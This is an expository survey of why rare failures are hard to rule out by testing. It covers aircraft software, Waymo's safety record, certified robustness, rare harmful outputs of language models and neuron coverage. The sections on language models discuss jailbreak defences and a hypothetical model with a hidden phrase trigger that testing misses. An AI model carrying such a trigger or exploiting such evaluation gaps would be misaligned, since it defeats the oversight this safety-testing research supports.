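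The argument depends on the six channels failing independently. If all six missed the same obstacle even once in 800,000 cases, perhaps because it was the same colour as the gravel, the detector would not meet its target. Testing for this directly would take about 2.5 million pictures of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues instead propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module rely on different parts of the image, but two channels could pass this test and still both fail on a grey object in poor light.

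Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote ordinary software for the same task. Combining the programs made failures rarer, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft regulators commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

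*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

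Testing flight software is difficult partly because it handles at least ten inputs a second, and each one could cause a failure. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same calculation would give 1.32 years of testing. Butler and Finelli warn against relying on this, since slower systems usually do more work for each input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The second problem also arises when people grade a language model's answers.

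Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system that testers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 71 times. Testing finds the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

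Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. Under one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for t hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a million more is 0.1%. For a tester to be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, they must have been almost as confident before the test began.

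Such a belief could come from the developer's record, but records are usually short. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Combining the record with a clean test helps, but not nearly enough to reach one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

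### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing that driverless cars are no worse on those measures would take fewer miles.

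| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

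Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has since covered almost exactly the distance in the first row, largely by carrying passengers. It lists about 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities through June 2026.

These miles don't yet show that the cars cause fewer deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports at least one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. The robotaxi may not have been to blame, but Waymo's comparisons and the human figures both count crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. Even with none, it would be 1.10. If there are no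 other deaths, the bound will drop below 1.09 after about 435 million miles in total. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for cars on city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of the expected 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Chance matters more with so few crashes, but even allowing for it, the reduction is at least 87% if the human benchmark is right.

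Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average. With that average, human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

With this many miles, the main uncertainty about injuries is the comparison with human drivers. Waymo takes the human crash rate from police reports and raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be closer to three quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it almost never snows in these cities and that the comparison doesn't account for the time of day. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)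 object that many of the human drivers had old cars without automatic emergency braking. These objections are fair, but they could explain the whole difference only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Clubic reports that the robotaxis had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

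*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's record goes back to 2019, and miles driven by an older version of the software are evidence about the current one only if later changes haven't made it worse. The comparison also leaves out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that no number of miles on city streets could have ruled out.

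## Making samples go further with smoothness, added noise and rare-event estimates

A tester who samples at random with no other knowledge of a system needs about 3/p clean tests to rule out failure rates above p. Extra knowledge can make each test more informative. If the output can only change slowly as the input changes, one test also covers nearby inputs. If the output can change abruptly, averaging it over random noise added to the input can smooth it. A tester who has some idea where the failures are can sample those areas more heavily, then correct the failure count for the uneven sampling.

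### Limits on how fast an output can change

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Suppose a controller computes a safety score from one input between 0 and 1, the score must not fall below 0, and K is 10. If a test at 0.01 gives a score of at least 0.1, the score can't fall below 0 anywhere between 0 and 0.02, because moving the input by 0.01 changes the score by at most 0.1. Fifty such tests, at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, cover the whole interval. Where the score is higher, the tests can be further apart.

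The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If distance is measured as the largest change in any one input, each test covers a small cube, and d inputs require 50^d tests. That is 125,000 tests for three inputs, about 10^17 for ten, and about 10^1332 for a 784-pixel image.

The constant K has to be proved, because the steepest change a tester has measured is only a lower limit on it. The narrow peak that a ReLU network can contain has a slope of a million, but two random inputs would almost always both miss it and give a measured slope of zero. With the true constant of a million, the tester would need 5 million tests instead of 50.

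The simplest way to prove a bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that this bound can be very loose. For example, if one layer multiplies x by 10 and leaves y alone, and the next multiplies y by 10 and leaves x alone, together they stretch distances by at most 10, but the product of their constants is 100. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million.

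One solution is to build the network from layers that never increase distances, such as rotations, so that the product is 1. Hu and colleagues trained such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. They left out attention, which language models use to combine information from different words, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

A known Lipschitz constant K gives each tested image a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter its label. For a yes-or-no classifier, the radius is the size of the output divided by K. With more classes, it depends on the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Researchers don't try to cover all possible images this way. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network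 labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least some chosen size. *LiST* (2026) explains that this is a lower limit on the network's true accuracy against the worst possible change of that size. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit, since a better attack might exist.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not need a Lipschitz constant for the original network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, then returns the label that f gives most often.

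The vote can correct f's errors when they are confined to a small region. Suppose f takes a single number and is wrong only on an interval two millionths wide. If σ is 0.1, fewer than one in 100,000 noisy copies of an input in that interval will also fall inside it, so the smoothed classifier gets the right answer where f does not. This resembles the self-correction of linear functions, except that no equation links f's answers at different inputs. If f is wrong over a wide area, the vote will be wrong too.

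Suppose f labels a noisy copy of an image "cat" with probability at least p, which is above one half. An attacker then alters the image by a total distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. The certified radius follows in three steps:

1. Find the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that call a share p of the original noisy copies "cat", Cohen and colleagues show that the one most vulnerable to this change has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with "cat" on the near side.
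2. Locate the boundary. Only noise along the direction of the change now matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it.
3. Move the image. The boundary is now only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this distance is positive.

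The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The tester has to estimate p by counting labels. If all n noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.999931 and R is about 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
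| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as many samples add only about half a σ to the radius at the bottom of the table. A larger σ would increase the radius faster, but the noise would also hide more of the image.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier's response to small changes in that one image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A different camera angle would usually change the image far more. The classifier may also give the same wrong label throughout the radius. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in 1,000 could be false.

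Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Prediction is faster because 100 noisy copies are often enough, but with that few the system gave no answer 12% of the time. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The versions of the system used for these radii correctly labelled 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images.

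Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, and the network generally needs special training on noisy images. Their method runs the network once, approximates its response to noise by a straight-line extrapolation, and draws samples from the approximation. They report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and argue that the certificates remain valid, but the confidence bound applies to the approximation rather than to the network. A straight-line extrapolation is accurate for small changes, but the noise is not small. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has a total length of about 194.

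Hu and colleagues report that their Lipschitz networks, which can be certified without sampling, reach up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 than earlier Lipschitz networks. Progress since 2019 has thus mainly meant certifying more images, and doing so faster, against changes of about the same small size.

### Certificates for language models

According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the Gaussian theory doesn't carry over directly to text because a tester can't add a little noise to a word, as they can to a pixel. For models that also accept images, the tester can add noise to the image, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that the usual number of samples is impractical for models this large. It also works out how the radius shrinks with fewer samples.

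A defence called SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model has been tricked into a harmful answer. Let α be the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the chance of the vote stopping the attack with N copies is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

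With 11 copies, the vote stops 98.8% of attacks if α is 80%, but only 24.7% if α is 40%. To calculate α, the original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimates the decline from known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new attack written in plain English might survive a few typos much better than the known attacks. The image certificate doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every change within the radius.

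Other certificates give no radius and use the binomial bounds that apply to any random sample. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts from a stated distribution and bounds the share that get a safe response. *BEAVER* (2025) first computes guaranteed bounds on a model's output probabilities for each prompt, then samples prompts. It counts a model as risky on a prompt if the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a leaked set of Enron emails. From 300 adversarial prompts, it concludes with 95% confidence that each of five models is risky on at least 42% of the distribution.

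When harmful outputs are rare, plain sampling usually finds none, so its lower bound on the harm rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gets a higher lower bound by steering the text towards harmful outputs. Such a bound can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but proving that it is safe would require an upper bound.

### Sampling where failures are likely

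Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights the results to correct for this. If an input x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over all tests is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

If a 32-input AND gate has its output stuck at 0 and the tester makes each input 1 with probability 31/32, about 36% of draws hit the failure, and each hit has a weight of 6.4 × 10^−10. Multiplying 0.36 by this weight gives 2.3 × 10^−10, or one in 4.3 billion, which is the failure rate for uniform draws. A hundred draws estimate this rate to within about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 240 billion draws for the same precision.

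Now suppose the gate is also wrong when all its inputs are 0. The true failure rate is twice as high, but the biased draws will hit the second failure only once in 2^160 tries. The tester will still estimate one in 4.3 billion, with the same apparent precision as before. The estimate is unbiased only because that one draw in 2^160 would have an enormous weight.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends a partial remedy for physical systems such as ships and drones. The tester draws some cases from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation. If half the draws are normal, no weight can exceed 2, so an overlooked failure can't suddenly overturn the estimate. DNV uses this mixture to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at, say, 99.9% confidence, and reports tighter bounds than plain sampling gives for a simulated cruise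 control and a simulated drone. The bound depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions being realistic. The targeted tests don't reveal failures outside the suspected region, so the rule of three still applies to those failures, counting only the normal half of the tests.

Splitting breaks a rare event into steps. If a one-in-a-million failure requires a score to pass six thresholds, and one sample in ten passes each threshold after passing the one before, the tester can estimate each fraction with perhaps 1,000 samples. After each step, the tester discards the samples that fell short, copies the rest and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold. Multiplying the six fractions gives an estimate of the failure rate. The method needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failing, so it doesn't help find a secret password if every wrong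 guess gets the same reply.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran one of the first careful tests of such methods on language models. They used three small models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of code, and asked how often a model would rank a given word or word fragment as the most likely continuation. They measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion samples and chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

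Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target, did best, but its estimate was zero when it found none. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding a single example. They split the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, treated these as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate, but it could in principle work where a search would fail. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the scrambling function SHA-256, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

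In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of the same models. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from target to target than those from recombined parts, which tended to be too high. Overestimating is the safer mistake for someone deciding whether to release a model. Both methods depend on an assumption about how internal activity is distributed, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to that assumption.

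These experiments varied the input, but deployed chatbots also produce their answers partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

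Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the answers. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would include no unsafe answers 95% of the time.

The estimate for one wording of a request did not reliably predict the estimates for other wordings. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12. For the worst of 25 innocent rewordings, it was 1.5 × 10^−3, or 300 million times higher. The low figure may be wrong, since Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples.

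In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. After training, 128 samples per estimate were enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, on average, for events rarer than one in 10 million. With training included, this was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But most of these events were appearances of a single chosen word or fragment in text from GPT-2, a small model. They were chosen because their true probability is easy to calculate, which also made the training signal easy to define, whereas an event such as "deletes an important database" would be much harder to turn into a training signal.

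Yang and colleagues also warn that the usual check on importance sampling, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when the altered model has missed an entire failure mode. The AND gate with two failures is an example.

Two other methods avoid training a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits an answer step by step, accepting or rejecting each edit. Yang and colleagues tried this on their own test events and got no hits for those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that the model's internal activity suggests are likely to end badly.

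### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A developer may want to know the risk from a million queries after testing only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by extrapolating from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln p for the riskiest query should shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

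Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In most of these experiments, "risk" meant the probability of one particular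 harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates in a similar way, using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately. In both studies, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source.

Extrapolation can't predict a failure that is unrelated to the risks in the sample. Suppose a second model is identical to the one in the example above, except that it always gives full instructions when a query contains a certain phrase, found in one query in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test queries contains the phrase. In that case, both models produce the same ten largest values, fitted line and forecast of 13% for 100,000 queries. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries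 contains the phrase and so gets a harmful answer from the second model.

More samples per query wouldn't help, because the two models behave identically on every query without the phrase. The forecast depends on the worst queries being more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. That is plausible for ordinary harmful requests, where some wordings work a little better than others, but false for a hidden trigger. We can't tell from the ten largest risks in the test set which case applies.

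## Coverage measures for neural networks and whether they find errors

A programmer who can't test every input can at least check that the tests run every line of the program, and add tests for any lines they miss. This check is useless for a neural network, because most networks run the same code for every input. Processing a single photograph runs nearly every line, whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore measure coverage of something else, usually neurons. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on this approach, the earliest from 2017.

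### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. The tester picks a threshold t and counts the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

A small network from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, shows how the measure works. It has two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons. The first layer computes

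A = ReLU(4x + y), B = ReLU(−2y), C = ReLU(−x + y),

and the second computes

D = ReLU(2A − 7B + C), E = ReLU(3A + 6B − 5C), F = ReLU(−A + 4B + 9C).

| Input (x, y) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, these two inputs reach 100% neuron coverage, since each of the six neurons is positive at least once. However, x is 0 in both tests, so the weights attached to x have no effect on the results. If training had produced −4x instead of 4x in neuron A, both tests would give the same values. But on the input (1, 0), the outputs D, E and F would all be 0 instead of 8, 12 and 0.

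Large networks can be almost as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. However, the result depends heavily on the threshold, and the definition of coverage provides no basis for choosing one. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on 100 ordinary images each, with the outputs in each layer scaled to the range 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75.

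Fault coverage in chip testing counts the faults that the tests can detect, so a chip with any of those faults fails. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that exceed an activation threshold during testing, but a neuron can exceed it and still contribute to a wrong answer. Even 100% neuron coverage therefore does not rule out any class of errors, unless someone shows separately that errors of that class always appear once every neuron has been active.

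### Finer measures

Later criteria are harder to satisfy. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, describe several from DeepGauge, a testing tool published in 2018. Multi-section coverage divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. Boundary coverage does the same for the two regions above and below that range. Suppose a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training, k is 5, and three tests give 1, 3 and 12. The tests reach two of the five sections (40%) and one of the two outside regions (50%). If this is a ReLU neuron, its output can't go below 0, so no test can reach the lower region.

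Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. In ordinary code, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", four tests are enough:

| a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true |
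| false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | false |

Each row differs from the next in one condition: first a > 3, then b = 0, then c ≠ 4.

In the network version, a neuron in one layer is treated as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. The tester looks for two inputs that switch the first neuron on or off without switching any other neuron in its layer, and that also switch the second neuron. In the small network, (1, −0.1) and (0, −1) are such a pair for A and D. From the first input to the second, A and D switch off, B stays on and C stays off.

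But B also rises from 0.2 to 2, and that alone would have switched D off. Unlike a true-or-false condition, a neuron can stay on while its value grows tenfold. Sun and colleagues recognise that on/off changes don't capture everything a network does, and add three more criteria that account for changes in value.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts the on/off combinations of neurons within a layer. Two neurons have four combinations, so the three pairs in the first layer of the small network have 12. The two tests that gave 100% neuron coverage reach only six of them. Large layers have far too many combinations for tests to cover them all, and some never occur. No input to the small network switches on A, B and C together, because B and C are both on only when x and y are negative, which turns A off.

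Ma and colleagues tried the pairwise version on two networks that read handwritten digits. One network misclassified 9.9% of about 8,000 tests built to cover pairs, and none of 10,000 random tests. But the choice of images put random testing at a disadvantage. They started with 1,000 images, removed the 266 for which random changes had already exposed an error in at least one network, and compared the methods on 50 of the rest. The coverage tests also came from a solver that looked for the smallest change meeting each target, which may explain some of the difference.

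Mutation testing scores a test set by making deliberately damaged copies of a system, called mutants, and counting how many the tests can tell from the original, or "kill". DeepMutation, which Marijan and Gotlieb describe, puts faults into the training data, trains new networks on it and counts how many of these mutants the tests detect. This is closer to chip testing, because the tests are scored against a list of faults. But Marijan and Gotlieb object that the basic alterations may not represent real faults well, and another project found that networks of different depths need different alterations. Training also involves random choices, so even a network retrained on undamaged data can differ from the original.

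### Studies of coverage and errors

The errors in most studies are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Researchers often make them with gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the network towards a wrong answer most quickly.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage exposes more errors. Their eight networks had between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Six classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and two chose steering angles from road images. The researchers gave two standard attacks a second goal of spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the weight on this goal and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images the network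 got wrong, separately for each combination of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds.

Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation (0.76 and 0.75), both for the same digit network under the same attack. Thirty-three were negative, and eight could not be calculated. Average correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.10, depending on the attack and threshold.

As the weight on the coverage goal increased, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. This is evidence against the idea that testers will find more errors by pursuing coverage. It doesn't prove that coverage itself hides errors, since a search with two goals usually does worse on each of them.

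Trying to increase coverage also distorted the tests. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until coverage rose by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as 8, the digit that tends to activate the most neurons.

Yan and colleagues used eight networks and three datasets to test whether a network improves when its developers retrain it on tests with higher coverage. They measured quality by accuracy on adversarial examples and found no consistent increase. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a dataset of satellite images and a larger network, and got the same result.

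Yang and colleagues also compared failed tests that activated new neurons with failed tests that didn't. Retraining on the first kind gave no significant advantage on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though a small advantage could still exist. The same study found that gradient attacks produced significantly more failures than coverage-guided tests (p < 0.001).

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had already reached a similar conclusion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suggest that earlier studies seemed to show that coverage finds errors because they were searching for adversarial examples. These examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, whereas natural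 inputs occupy very little of it. A search designed to cause errors will therefore find them and raise coverage at the same time, even if coverage does nothing to help find them.

### Replies and newer measures

Coverage-guided tools do find real failures. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) built *DeepHunter*, which repeatedly rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images and keeps the batches that increase coverage. They report that it produced useful tests on seven networks and three datasets. Yan and colleagues found that retraining against gradient attacks doesn't fix the failures that coverage-guided tools find, and that retraining on those failures doesn't fix the ones gradient attacks find, so a developer has reason to use both.

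This may be because gradient attacks can't rotate or blur an image. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting DeepHunter to the kinds of changes gradient attacks make. Retraining against gradient attacks still didn't repair the failures DeepHunter found. The tool therefore finds something that gradient attacks miss, but it's unclear whether the coverage score helps, because failures that raised coverage were no better for retraining than those that didn't.

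Yan et al. (2020), a different group from the one behind the Yan study above, are more favourable. They find that coverage measures based on a network's internal structure and other kinds of coverage complement each other, and they identify practical uses for existing measures.

Another reply is that the early measures were too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which replaces thresholds with the statistical spread of a layer's outputs. For a layer of m neurons, they calculate the covariance of every pair of neurons, which measures how strongly the two vary together, and each neuron's own variance. The layer's score is

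(sum of the absolute values of all m² entries) / m²,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The measure takes account of how neurons vary together, and the tester has no threshold to choose. In their experiments, it outperformed the older criteria.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 10.42%. The last layer also supplied over 89% of the total in every network they tried, so the score barely reflects the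 other layers. The score has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

The two groups also disagree about what a good test set is. Yuan and colleagues assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than images altered by an attack too weak to change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues argue that such images can be useful because they lie closer to the boundary between two answers. To check, they made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered images killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

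Measures based on the inputs may do better. Kim and colleagues describe one that uses a second network to summarise images by a few features, then counts the combinations of those features that the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It depends on the second network picking features that matter, and anyone using it to certify a system would have to justify the choice of features.

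Guo and colleagues still list how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open challenge. Kim and colleagues note that the field has no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, and that coverage studies have looked almost entirely at adversarial examples. The results so far justify using coverage to look for gaps in a test set, but they do not justify treating a high score as evidence that errors are absent.

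### What a trained network lacks

Unlike a stuck wire, a learned error usually has no single location that a test can target. If an obstacle detector misses grey objects on gravel, for example, its developers may not find any single weight that is wrong, and retraining it on pictures of grey objects may change almost every weight a little.

Yan and colleagues point out that running a new statement in a program exercises a new piece of its function, while activating a new neuron may not. The network's behavior may depend on the whole pattern of values in a layer. Even if every neuron stood for one clear concept, coverage could miss important cases. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage without testing how the network responds to a stop sign on an empty road.

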